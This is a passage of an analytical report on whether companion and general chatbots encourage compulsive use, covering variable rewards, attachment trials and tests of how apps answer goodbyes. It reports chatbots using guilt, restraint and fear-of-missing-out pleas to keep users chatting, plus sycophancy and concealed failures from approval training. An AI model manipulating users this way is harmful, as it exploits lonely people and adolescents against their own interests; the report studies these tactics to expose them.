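Training on approval and training on retention diverge most when a good reply would end the conversation. Approval training tends to produce agreement, reassurance and sometimes concealment of failures, as in the booking task, but it doesn't directly reward keeping anyone awake. The user who needs to sleep might well give a thumbs-up to a kind good night and a thumbs-down to a plea to keep talking. Rewarding the chatbot for getting another message favours the plea, even if the user finds it annoying.

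Retention over a month is harder to predict, because people may return to a chatbot because it solves their problems, because it is good company or because they have failed to stop. All three count equally towards the return rate. Chai's tests suggest that the most effective way to raise that rate includes avoiding replies that people dislike, so training on long-term retention might discourage the crudest pleas. It could instead favour a chatbot that says a warm good night and leaves the user looking forward to tomorrow. That would be pleasant for most people, but it could make the habit harder for someone like Dana to break.

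Premise 3 has stronger support for flattery than for pressure to stay. Experiments with real people, an analysis of preference data and simulated training all support the claim that training on approval can produce sycophancy, though not on every topic. Chai's experiments show that selecting replies for engagement increases use, but nobody has published a comparison of what otherwise identical chatbots say after training on approval and after training on retention.

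## Whether chatbot replies work as variable rewards

A popular form of the carry-over claim is that a chatbot is like a slot machine. The user types a message, waits a moment and gets a reply that may be dull or wonderful, then tries again. Shen and Yoon (2025) gave this comparison an academic form. According to *Four dark addiction patterns in AI chatbot interfaces including dopamine mechanisms* (2026), a summary of their paper, they identified four patterns that might encourage addiction:

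- Replies differ each time, which they liken to the uncertain rewards of a slot machine.
- Text appears word by word or fades in, which may signal that a reward is coming.
- Notifications give users the impression that the chatbot cares and wants to talk.
- Empathetic and agreeable replies make users feel understood.

The slot machine comparison depends mainly on the varying replies, because feeling understood could keep people chatting even if every reply were predictable. Shen and Yoon took the link with dopamine from neuroscience research and did not measure it in chatbot users.

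### Five conditions for a variable reward

A chatbot feature works as a variable reward only if five things are true:

1. The user repeats an action, such as sending a message.
2. The action sometimes brings an outcome that the user values.
3. The user notices that the outcome is unpredictable.
4. The outcome comes quickly enough to invite another try.
5. The unpredictability itself affects what the user does, beyond the effect of the outcome's value.

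Many harmless activities meet the first four conditions. A friend's jokes vary in quality, but people keep listening because the jokes are funny on average, and they would listen just as happily if every joke were good. The table applies the first four conditions to five chatbot features. Only an experiment can properly test the last condition.

| Feature | Repeated action | Valued outcome | Unpredictability the user notices | Quick resolution |
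|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation between replies | Sending a message | Often | Sometimes only in the wording | Yes |
| Regenerate button | Pressing the button | Often | Yes | Yes |
| Unprompted messages | Checking the app | For attached users | In timing and content | Once opened |
| Uneven praise | Sending a message | Perhaps | Unclear | Yes |
| Random card draws in companion apps | Paying for a draw | Yes | Yes | Yes |

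### Random variation between replies

A chatbot usually chooses each piece of text partly at random, using probabilities from a language model, so the same question can get a different reply each time. *Ask Again* (2026) analysed about 20,000 answers each from ChatGPT and Gemini to repeated questions. At most 0.06 per cent of the pairs of answers to the same question had identical text. But ChatGPT's lists of recommendations stayed very similar, scoring about 0.95 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with about 0.69 for Gemini's.

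To work as variable rewards, chatbot replies must vary in how much the user values them, not just in wording. If a user would rate every version of a recipe between 7.8 and 8.2 out of 10, no version can be much better or worse than expected, even if no two share a sentence. Differences between versions matter more in fiction, where one version of a scene may delight the user and another may ruin it.

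*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) lists variable rewards among 37 manipulative or deceptive designs that could appear in chatbots. It suggests that a company could increase engagement by making replies more random, but it names no product that does this.

### The regenerate button as a repeated gamble

Many chatbots have a button that makes them answer the same message again. This button is the part of an ordinary chatbot conversation most like a slot machine's lever, because one tap produces a new reply within seconds and the user can see how much the replies differ.

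The gamble differs from a slot machine if the user can go back to an earlier reply. Suppose that the quality of each reply is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. The expected quality of the best of $n$ replies is

$$100 \times \frac{n}{n+1}$$

which is 50 after one reply, 67 after two, 80 after four and 90 after nine. The second reply adds 17 points on average, but the tenth adds less than one. Someone who just wants a good reply therefore has less and less reason to press the button. A slot machine has no such brake, since the next play is worth the same whatever came before. Pressing on after an excellent reply would look more like gambling than pressing after a poor one.

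Many people who ask again want something fixed. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) examined a creative assistant and found that users reformulated requests more often in chat (44 per cent) than when searching a gallery (33 per cent). In chat, they mostly wanted to change what they had just seen, for instance by making a design bluer. Typing a correction gives the user some control over the next result, whereas the regenerate button leaves it to chance.

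Chai's tests offer indirect evidence that uncertainty about the next reply isn't the app's main attraction. When Irvine and colleagues filtered out replies that users were likely to retry, more people were still using the app a month later. If people came back for the thrill of retrying, giving them less reason to retry should have driven some of them away. The filter probably also improved the average reply, so the test can't rule out that uncertainty attracted users to a lesser degree, or attracted a few of them strongly. But better replies seem to have mattered more to most people.

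### Unprompted messages and notifications

A notification doesn't reward something the user has just done, so the relevant action would be checking the app. This makes unprompted messages more like a variable-interval schedule, where a reward becomes available after an unpredictable time and the user collects it at the next check. The uncertainty may encourage regular checking, even though checking more often doesn't bring more messages. If a companion writes every three hours on average, a user who checks every five minutes will find about eight messages a day, the same number as a user who checks every hour.

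When a phone alerts users to each message, they no longer have even that reason to check. The alert then works mainly as a cue that can trigger an existing habit, which is how Flayelle and colleagues classified personalised notifications.

For *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues followed a scripted walk-through of five popular companion apps in November 2025. One of them, Linky, sent dozens of notifications a day, mostly with suggestive content. To turn them off, users had to change at least four settings on two screens. Linky also lets people message one another, and it was not clear which notifications came from people and which from AI characters. That could make an alert harder to ignore, because a real person might be waiting. The researchers recorded the apps' design but did not test how users respond to it.

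### Praise that comes unevenly

In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) measured how often a chatbot praises its users. They analysed 17,930 conversation turns from a trial in which young adults discussed their careers with a GPT-4o agent. In the larger of the trial's two studies, the agent praised or validated participants in 52 per cent of its turns, although its instructions told it not to be overly agreeable. The rate stayed between 48 and 57 per cent whether participants were exploring options, describing a hard day or typing a minimal answer, but rose to 67 per cent after they committed to something.

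At this rate, praise is almost as unpredictable to the user as a coin flip. But people may not notice when it is missing, especially since about 40 per cent of the praise in a checked sample consisted of brief openers such as "Great". The amount of praise also did not predict how engaging or enjoyable participants found the activities.

That null result is weak evidence about unpredictability. Individual participants received praise in 24 to 73 per cent of turns. Across that range, the variance, $p(1-p)$, only varies between 0.18 and 0.25, so praise was fairly unpredictable for everyone, and nobody received it every time or on a fixed pattern. Participants also attended scheduled sessions, so the trial could not show whether praise made people choose to come back.

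Likes on social media are a better candidate for a learned social reward. A teenager posts a photo, checks the response and learns what friends approve of. *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (2024) applies the same idea to Reddit, where upvotes and awards may lead people to repeat whatever earned them. It also describes vicarious reinforcement, in which bystanders learn from the praise others receive. It cites research in which users of the streaming site Twitch imitated behaviour they had seen, especially that of high-status users.

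A chatbot's praise lacks much of this. It is private, so it brings no standing among friends and teaches bystanders nothing. It also depends only weakly on what the user says. Psychologists call the relevant quantity contingency, the difference a behaviour makes to the chance of a reward:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{praise} \mid \text{behaviour}) - P(\text{praise} \mid \text{other behaviour})$$

If a teenager's funny posts get plenty of likes 80 per cent of the time and dull ones do so 20 per cent of the time, the contingency is the difference, 60 percentage points. In the study by Nepal and colleagues, the contingency was only 10 to 19 points for messages that committed to a plan, depending on the comparison, and close to zero for most other kinds of message.

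Almost automatic praise from a chatbot can teach people little about which messages are good, but it could still reinforce sending messages, because someone who sends nothing gets no praise. Whether it does so in adolescents probably depends on whether they care about such praise, since approval from classmates is valuable partly because classmates can withhold it.

### Game mechanics in companion apps

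Some companion apps copy rewards directly from games. Joshi and colleagues documented the streak, and the other examples below come from Rauh and colleagues.

| Mechanic | Example | Can the user predict the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Daily reward | Replika, Linky and Paradot give in-app currency for the first visit each day | Yes |
| Streak | Replika rewards users who log in every day for a week | Yes |
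| Relationship level | Replika, Linky and Paradot track the "relationship" with a character and unlock features at higher levels | If the app explains the rule |
| Card draw | Linky users spend in-app currency on random cards of varying rarity | No |
| Slot machine mini-game | Linky's game centre includes them | No |

Daily rewards and streaks can bring people back because the reward is certain and missing a day means losing something. Relationship levels can also be predictable, like levels in a role-playing game, although Paradot sometimes raised the user's level without explaining why. Calling all of these "variable rewards" would confuse predictable rewards with unpredictable ones, which encourage use in different ways.

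Linky's card draws are essentially loot boxes in a chat app. The gaming evidence applies to them fairly directly, including the concern about gambling when users buy the currency for draws with real money. But the draws are not evidence that conversation is a variable reward, because removing them would not change how predictable the characters' replies are.

These mechanics are also far from universal. Another of the five apps, Nomi, had no games, levels or shop, so someone who uses it compulsively must be responding to something else.

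### Getting exactly what one wants

The best argument against the slot machine comparison is the "AI Genie" appeal that Shen and colleagues described. Users get whatever they want with little effort, which resembles continuous reinforcement more than variable rewards. One user who reported addictive use had created a fantasy world with no problems and everything under their control.

Shen and colleagues tied five design features to the three kinds of addictive use: customisation, multiple simultaneous chats, agreeableness, emotional manipulation and instant replies. They did not include unpredictable replies, and they described the chatbots' positivity as "predictable", although two of the researchers, Shen and Yoon, had proposed unpredictability as an addictive pattern in an earlier paper.

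Other evidence also points to the content of replies and the ease of getting them. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 25, of whom 74 said they felt dependent. Those who felt dependent used chatbots more often and agreed more strongly that they did so to make life easier. Of the questions about chatbot design, only the one about validation and support passed the study's statistical thresholds. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after a message expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation tended to last more than twice as long. Neither result shows cause and effect. For example, someone already infatuated may both write romantic messages and stay longer.

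A randomised trial gives better evidence that a chatbot's manner can make people want to return. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They varied how strongly it sought a relationship, for example through warmth, humour and simulated emotion. At first, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Even so, the relationship-seeking versions increased participants' intention to seek AI companionship in future.

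Wanting and liking therefore diverged, as incentive sensitisation theory describes in addiction, although the researchers had not made the rewards less predictable. Ordinary variation between replies could still have contributed to this divergence in every group.

The argument from ease has two weaknesses. First, people are bad at reporting how reward schedules influence them, and a slot machine player would also be more likely to mention winning than variance. Second, a reward that comes every time usually stops being exciting. *Translating Behavioral Theory into Technological Interventions* (2020) describes a health app that gave users virtual fish for their aquarium but skipped a day after every fourth or fifth fish so that they would not tire of the reward. Some chatbot users may not tire of replies because each new story gives them something new to want. One user in Shen and colleagues'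 collection did say that the variety of new responses was "unmatched", but variety does not require uncertainty, because someone can expect a new and enjoyable reply every time.

### A 90 per cent chatbot and a 20 per cent chatbot

Two invented chatbots show where the explanations disagree. Steady satisfies its user on 90 per cent of tries, and Patchy does so on 20 per cent. If the user presses regenerate until a reply is good enough, the average number of extra presses is

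$$\frac{1-p}{p}$$

which is 0.11 for Steady and 4 for Patchy. Patchy's user presses the button 36 times as often, without any addiction or love of uncertainty. A company that counted presses as engagement would conclude that the worse chatbot was the more compelling one.

Session length can mislead in the same way. A user who wants nine good replies in an evening needs about 10 tries with Steady and 45 with Patchy. Whether the user keeps going depends on how much effort each try takes. If a good reply is worth 1 and the effort of a try is 0.1 on the same scale, the average net gain per try is 0.8 with Steady and 0.1 with Patchy. If the effort is 0.3, Steady is still worth using, but the user loses an average of 0.1 per try with Patchy, so a user who cares only about value should stop using Patchy at once.

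| Behaviour | If ease and value drive use | If unpredictability drives use |
|---|---|---|
| Regenerating | Stops once a reply is good enough | Often continues after a good reply |
| Session length | Longer with Patchy only while each try is worth the effort | Longer with Patchy even when trying is no longer worthwhile |
| Choosing to quit | Harder with Steady, which offers reliable comfort | Harder with Patchy, where the next try might be the good one |

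The unpredictability column depends on Patchy's rewards being uncertain enough to matter. If all good replies are equally valuable, the variance is 0.16 for Patchy and 0.09 for Steady, a modest difference. Patchy looks more like a loot box if its rare successes are much better than Steady's routine ones.

Both explanations make the same prediction about what happens if the good replies suddenly stop, perhaps after a bad update. Two failures in a row have only a 1 per cent chance with Steady, so the user soon realises that something has changed. With Patchy, a losing run becomes that unlikely only after 21 failures, because

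$$0.8^{21} \approx 0.009$$

Partial reinforcement slows extinction, so Patchy's user may take longer to quit once the product stops working. But most people who describe being addicted to a chatbot want to stop while it still gives them what they want.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied only the predictability of a chatbot's replies or praise, though several come close. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) varied what a chatbot said when users tried to leave, and tested whether curiosity, guilt, anger or enjoyment explained the effect. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) replaced some newly written answers with stored ones and found no detectable change in whether visitors asked a second question. But visitors could not predict a stored answer they had never seen, so the experiment did not test predictability.

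Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025) used the language of prediction errors in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*. They had 334 people discuss emotional topics with a chatbot, scored how positive each participant message was, and compared that score with an expected one. Positive differences predicted greater happiness after the conversation. However, they set the expected score at the neutral midpoint for a participant's first message and at that first message's score for all later ones. The measure therefore captured how positive people were and how much their mood improved, but not whether the chatbot's replies surprised them.

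A decisive experiment would randomly assign users of a storytelling chatbot to three versions, all drawing on the same pool of good and plain replies that independent judges had rated beforehand:

- The random version gives a good reply on half of tries, as if by coin flip.
- The alternating version gives a good reply on every second try, and tells users so.
- The reliable version gives a good reply every time.

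The random and alternating versions offer the same average quality at the same speed, so a difference in how often people return to them would show the effect of unpredictability. Announcing each good reply just before it arrived would not make the random version predictable, because people could not predict the announcements. If ease drives use, people should return most to the reliable version and about equally to the other two. A similar experiment could compare praise given after random messages with praise given after every second message.

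The researchers would need to let people choose when to chat, and measure regeneration after good replies, return visits, failed attempts to stop and lost sleep. They would also need many participants to detect a rare harm. If random replies raised the share of users who lost control from 2 to 4 per cent, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level would require about

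$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times (0.02 \times 0.98 + 0.04 \times 0.96)}{(0.04-0.02)^2} \approx 1{,}140$$

people in each group, followed for months. Deliberately exposing adolescents to a version that might harm them would be hard to justify. A safer trial would start with adults who already use an unpredictable product and make it more predictable for some of them. Regenerating after a good reply is probably much more common than losing control, so a smaller trial could look for that first.

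## Attachment and pressure to stay, in games and companion chatbots

Someone can struggle to stop without hoping for a lucky reward. A player may log in every evening because nine teammates are waiting, and a teenager may keep a chat open because the character has just written that it hates being alone. Three mechanisms other than variable reward could be at work:

- Attachment is an emotional bond with a particular character or relationship, which a substitute can't easily replace.
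- Obligation is the feeling that staying away would let someone down or break a routine.
- Obstacles to leaving are features that make stopping more costly, or more trouble, than carrying on.

They call for different remedies. A simpler deletion page, for example, does nothing for someone who would grieve for the character.

### Avatars, guilds and daily tasks

Game players often become attached to their avatar, the figure that represents them. After two years in an online world, a player may have designed the avatar's face, earned its armour and made friends through it. The armour is worthless anywhere else, so the avatar also makes it harder to leave.

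Obligation is clearest in guilds, which are lasting teams of players. Suppose that a guild plans a three-hour battle that needs all ten members. Someone who stays away to revise for an exam wastes 27 hours of other people's time. If each member turns up 95 per cent of the time, the whole team is present on only

$$0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$$

of evenings, so the guild has good reason to press its members about attendance.

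Daily tasks create a similar duty without teammates, since a player who skips a day loses a reward or a streak. The Tamagotchi, a handheld toy from 1996, imposed a stronger duty. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) recounts that its owners had to look after a digital creature that died if they left it alone. They knew it wasn't alive, but many became very attached to it.

Online games can also make it awkward to stop, because players who leave mid-match may lose ranking points or cause their team to lose. Namvarpour and colleagues cite research in which players felt less frustrated when they could pause or save than when they had to quit abruptly mid-quest. Frustration at having to leave does not amount to loss of control.

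The evidence that any of these features causes problematic gaming is weak. Flayelle and colleagues reported a link between massively multiplayer games and gaming symptoms, but it could be due to the guilds, the avatars, or the kind of person who joins.

Obligation also makes symptoms harder to measure. Isla, the enthusiast with five symptoms and no disorder, gets irritable when the internet fails. If nine teammates are waiting for her, her irritation may be ordinary loyalty, but a questionnaire will record it as withdrawal. Marek keeps resolving to stop at midnight, and a guild that starts its battles at eleven could be part of his problem. These features plausibly make it harder for some adolescents to stop, but that claim is based on reasoning and correlations.

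### Attachment, liking and frequent use

The psychiatrist John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain children's bonds with their parents, and psychologists later extended it to adult relationships. An attachment figure serves four functions.

| Function | A child and a parent | A user and a companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Stays near the parent | Wants regular contact with this character |
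| Safe haven | Runs to the parent when frightened | Turns to the character when upset |
| Secure base | Explores the playground because the parent is nearby | Tries new things offline because of the character's support |
| Distress at separation | Cries when the parent leaves | Grieves or feels anxious when the character is unavailable |

Dana's 150 messages a day show frequent use and perhaps a wish for closeness, but it would be better evidence of attachment if Dana turned to this character after an argument at home and would not accept a different one that wrote equally well. People can use something constantly without being attached to it. Someone who checks a weather app ten times a day would happily switch to a better one. People can also like something without being attached to it, as when a person loves a comedian's work but never thinks of the comedian in a crisis.

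An attachment's health depends most on whether it provides a secure base, as a parent at the edge of the playground does by making it easier for the child to walk away. In his interview with Karpas, Julian De Freitas, a marketing researcher at Harvard Business School, drew a similar contrast between a good friend and someone needy who wants you there constantly. People go back to a good friend often, but they may also go back to the needy person, so counting visits would not tell the two apart.

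Distress at separation is easier to observe, because companies sometimes change or withdraw a companion. When the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, users described something like grief. Hiniker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, quote a user who said after a chatbot upgrade that "it doesn't feel like my relationship at all anymore". *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) argues that the sudden closure of a service could cause grief, depression and feelings of abandonment.

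*An Update on Character.ai* (2026) announced in October that the company had entered bankruptcy proceedings to sell itself, and that the platform will close if no buyer offers to keep it running. Nobody knows how many of its users would grieve, or for how long, because the accounts so far come from people upset enough to describe their grief.

### A month with a warmer chatbot

Kirk and colleagues measured distress at separation in their four-week trial with 2,028 UK adults. They made a language model's replies more or less relationship-seeking with a steering vector, a pattern added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity. They tested five versions, from the coldest, with the pattern subtracted at full strength, to the warmest, with it added at full strength. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional topics or UK policy, and gave some of the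 chatbots a memory of earlier conversations.

The relationship-seeking versions scored higher than the relationship-avoiding ones on four measures related to attachment, each on a 100-point scale.

| Measure | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Relying on the chatbot, for example wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions | +2.7 points |
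| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 points |

Participants' sadness at ending conversations grew by about 2 points a week across all versions of the chatbot, and slightly faster with the warmer ones. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Over the same month, their sense that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7 points a week.

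Kirk and colleagues treat this sadness as a sign of wanting and contrast it with the declining appeal of the relationship-seeking versions. The two did diverge on average, but sadness at a parting is not quite the same as the pull described by incentive sensitisation theory. People can be sad that a holiday is over without craving another. The trial also scheduled the conversations, so it could not show whether anyone would have returned too often. The 5.8-point increase in intention to seek AI companionship is closer to wanting, though it measures only intention, not behaviour.

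The researchers also classified individuals. For 23 per cent of participants, sadness at parting rose while liking fell, a pattern that the researchers call a signal of dependency formation. That figure sounds alarming but means little alone. Sadness rose for 68 per cent of people and liking fell for 41 per cent, so if the two trends were unrelated, 28 per cent would show the pattern by chance:

$$0.68 \times 0.41 \approx 0.28$$

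The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, which implies a rise from roughly 21 to 25 in 100. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, as companion users tend to, there was one extra case for every 11.

Attachment peaked when warmth was at half strength and was lower at full strength, perhaps because exaggerated emotion and claims of human experiences put people off. When the researchers rated 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, the median 2025 model was equivalent to a strength of 0.28, so ordinary chatbots are closer to the level that produced the most attachment than to full strength.

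At the end of the study, participants could finish at once or spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 per cent said goodbye. Those who did had reported much more sadness at parting than those who left, with an average of 66 compared with 36. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in a separate group of 1,506 adults who had talked to the chatbot only once, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups. Some of the goodbyes were probably just good manners, since the coldest version also received many, and overall the relationship-seeking versions did not receive significantly more than the relationship-avoiding ones.

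This attachment brought no measurable benefit to mental health. After four weeks, the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups did not differ in emotional health (a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being) or in loneliness and social connection. The warmer versions improved people's mood after a conversation by about 2.5 points more than the colder ones, but this effect faded over the month.

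After a month, people who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed policy. The policy group had improved relative to the single-conversation group, while the emotional-topics group had not changed. Kirk and colleagues therefore think the difference more likely reflects a missed benefit than a direct harm.

### What younger adolescents prefer

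The trial included only adults, so it can't show how a 13-year-old would respond. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) asked 284 US adolescents aged 11 to 15, each with a parent, to read two conversations about a student whose group had ignored their ideas. In the relational version, the chatbot wrote "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime". In the transparent version, it said that AI has no feelings and offered similar advice in a more informational tone.

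| Preferred chatbot | Adolescents | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | 67% | 53% |
| Transparent | 14% | 29% |
| Both equally | 19% | 18% |

These percentages leave out people who were unsure or wanted neither chatbot, including 31 of the adolescents. On a five-point scale, adolescents rated their emotional closeness to the relational chatbot at 3.6, compared with 2.8 for the transparent one, and they also trusted it more. They rated the relational chatbot's helpfulness at 4.3 on average, compared with 3.9 for the transparent one. Kim and colleagues conclude that the two seemed similarly helpful, because this difference was not statistically significant. But it was larger than the difference in trust, so some adolescents may have thought the relational chatbot gave better help.

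Adolescents who preferred the relational style had more anxiety and stress than those who preferred the transparent one, and their parents reported poorer family relationships. The differences were around half a standard deviation, but the estimates are rough because only about 35 adolescents preferred the transparent style. The results fit the idea that warmth appeals most to young people who get too little of it elsewhere. If that is right, these young people would also be the most exposed to a company that used warmth to keep them online.

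The adolescents read about a chatbot rather than talking to one, so the study measured first impressions, not attachment. The versions also differed in several ways. The transparent chatbot referred to itself as "it" and cited research to an upset child, and a reader could dislike that without wanting a machine to claim that it cares. A chatbot that was warm and honest about having no feelings would be a better test.

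### Characters that ask for care

A guild member who stays away lets down real people, but no one is waiting for a companion app's user to come back. That user can feel obliged to return only if they respond to the chatbot as if it were a person waiting for them.

Hiniker and colleagues interviewed people in romantic relationships with AI. One user's companion would suddenly write "Don't abandon me" in the middle of a cheerful chat. The user sometimes comforted her and sometimes regenerated the message, but said "when I regenerate, I feel bad" because it was like ignoring what she had said. Other users described chatbots that accused the user of not really loving them. One pointed out that such arguments quickly used up the free messages, after which the app charged for more.

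Knowing that the character is software may not help much. Michal Luria, who studies manipulative chatbot design at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that nearly all users know they are talking to an AI, but that knowing it does not change how their brains respond. Warmth may even make the character seem less like software. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants were more likely, by 11 points out of 100, to say that AI seemed conscious after a month with a relationship-seeking version. Someone who half believes that a character can suffer has a stronger reason to stay and comfort it.

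General assistants also prolong conversations, but usually with less emotional pressure. Hiniker and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Claude often praised a request, answered it and then offered something further, such as more ways to cook potatoes, which a user can ignore without feeling cruel. By contrast, when a user was worried about a 9 o'clock curfew, one romantic companion replied, "Nah, just a few more minutes won't hurt".

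These examples come from interviews, selected chat logs and the researchers' own conversations with Character.AI characters. They show that people can feel obligated to chatbots, as they can to toys like the Tamagotchi, but not how often this happens.

### How companion apps respond to goodbyes

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a working paper by De Freitas and two colleagues, first examines whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three collections of real conversations, 12 to 23 per cent contained a farewell, and the rate passed 50 per cent in some of the longest conversations.

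They then tested six popular companion apps with 200 goodbyes each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two researchers classified the companion's replies by which of six manipulative tactics they used, if any. All 1,200 farewells came from simulated users, although the paper's summary calls them "real farewells".

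| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37.4 per cent (374 of 1,000 replies) excludes Flourish, a well-being app that the researchers included as a contrast. With Flourish, the figure would be 31 per cent. An earlier version of the paper gave 43 per cent, which matches the same counts without Chai or Flourish (347 of 800). The difference between versions therefore seems to come from which apps the average covers, not from a change in how they behaved. All these averages weight each app equally, regardless of how many people use it.

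If 12 per cent of conversations include a goodbye and 37 per cent of goodbyes get a manipulative reply, users will get such a reply in about 4 per cent of their conversations. For people who say goodbye in half their conversations, a rate seen among some of the longest conversations, the figure rises to 19 per cent. The heaviest users of companion chatbots may therefore get these replies most often.

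The test does not show why the apps behave this way. Selecting replies for engagement could produce pleas to stay, but so could a character's written description. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a character written as a kidnapper in a thriller might well grab the user's arm as part of the story. Chai's developer has published the most about selecting replies for engagement, yet Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps. This is slight evidence against the simplest version of the explanation that training for engagement causes the behavior.

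### What people do after a plea to stay

De Freitas and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments, with plans published in advance. In the first, 1,161 US adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion that ran on GPT-4. The researchers told everyone to say goodbye and randomly varied Jessie's response. People could then leave immediately or chat for up to ten more minutes.

In the last experiment, another 1,137 adults read a short exchange with an invented app that included one of the same responses, then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table shows the results of the two experiments and each tactic's share of the apps' manipulative replies. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent, so some replies evidently used more than one tactic.

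| Tactic | Share in the apps | Example from the experiments | Messages sent after the goodbye | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | A plain goodbye | 0.23 | 46 |
| Suggesting the user is leaving too soon | 34% | "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 48 |
| Implying that leaving hurts the chatbot | 21% | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressing for an answer | 20% | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 60 |
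| Fear of missing out | 16% | "I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraining the user | 13% | "No, you're not going." | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | – | – |

All five tested tactics made people stay longer and send more messages. The widely quoted 14-fold rise applies only to the fear-of-missing-out tactic. It is the increase of 3.37 messages divided by the 0.23 that people sent after a plain goodbye, so it is large partly because almost nobody in the comparison group kept talking. The tactic kept people in the chat for an extra 82 seconds. One such delay every night would add up to about eight hours a year. That is far from an addiction, but a chatbot can repeat the tactic whenever a user tries to leave.

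Statistical analysis linked the extra messages to curiosity when the chatbot hinted at something unsaid, and to anger under all five tactics. Anger led people to send more messages but not to stay longer, as when they quickly told the chatbot off. Neither guilt nor enjoyment seemed to explain the extra messages. The evidence about feelings is weaker than the evidence that the tactics work, because people rated their feelings after the extra conversation, which could have coloured their answers.

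The second experiment, with 1,160 adults, supports the role of curiosity more directly. Fear of missing out raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 points out of 100 but left enjoyment at about 57. Fear of missing out worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation, so it did not depend on an established relationship and was more like a cliffhanger than attachment.

People's replies did show a sense of obligation. The researchers read 250 conversations in which someone had replied to a manipulative goodbye. The person was polite in 43 per cent of them and repeated that they were leaving in 75 per cent. One person suggested talking again "after 8:00 pm EST" when Jessie refused to let them go. Guilt may have had no measurable effect because people had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, whereas a user who has confided in a companion for a year might feel it strongly.

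The risk of losing users depends on the tactic. Neediness and restraint raised people's intention to quit by more than 20 points. Fear of missing out, the most effective tactic, did not raise it at all. Users may therefore push companies to drop the crudest pleas by abandoning apps that use them, but they are unlikely to do the same for appeals to fear of missing out. However, people were answering about an invented app, so their answers are only a rough guide to what they would do, especially with a companion they love.

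The participants in these experiments were all adults, with an average age between 42 and 46. They said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and staying longer did not keep them from going to bed. De Freitas and colleagues name adolescents and long-term use as priorities for further research. Their results are good evidence that a chatbot's reply can delay someone's departure, but they provide no evidence yet that it can make someone lose control over their use.

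### Deleting an account and other obstacles

Obstacles to leaving existed long before chatbots. De Freitas and colleagues cite research on social media in which companies made people confirm account deletion by email or allowed it only from a desktop computer. Another common trick is confirm-shaming, where the button for declining an offer reads something like "No, I like paying full price".

A companion app's deletion page can appeal to the character's supposed feelings. A warning such as "Your chats will be permanently erased" is fair because it protects people from a mistake. A message such as "Mia will be heartbroken if you go" (an invented example) gives the user no information and makes a routine step feel like a betrayal. It applies the same pressure as a needy goodbye, but when the user is trying to leave for good.

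Companion apps sometimes keep contacting users who try to leave. *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (2026) quotes someone who had deleted a chat's history, turned off its "away messages" and archived it, but on most days still got a notification in which the character tried to start talking again. For someone trying to quit, each notification is a cue to relapse. Default settings can have a similar effect. Rauh and colleagues examined five companion apps and found that all of them had defaults that made users lose time, money or privacy.

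Just as a player who quits a game loses their armour, a user who switches companion apps loses a shared history and has to start again with a character that knows nothing about them. But this may do less to keep people from leaving than it seems. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants clearly noticed when the chatbot remembered them, yet memory had little effect on most outcomes. They had only a month of history with it, so the result might differ for someone with years of conversations to lose.

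Namvarpour and colleagues warn that sudden restrictions can make teenagers feel that a companion has died. To make leaving easier, they suggest that conversations, like games, should have natural stopping points and let users save their place. A story would be easier to leave if its chapter ended at ten o'clock than if a timer cut it off mid-sentence.

### Where warmth becomes pressure

Companion chatbots' warmth does comfort people, as their defenders argue. De Freitas told Karpas that his team's earlier research had found that chatbots made people feel less lonely. Mood also improved in the UK trial, though the improvement faded and had no effect on mental health after a month. That trial studied the general population, and lonely people may benefit more. A rule that made every chatbot cold would take that comfort away from them.

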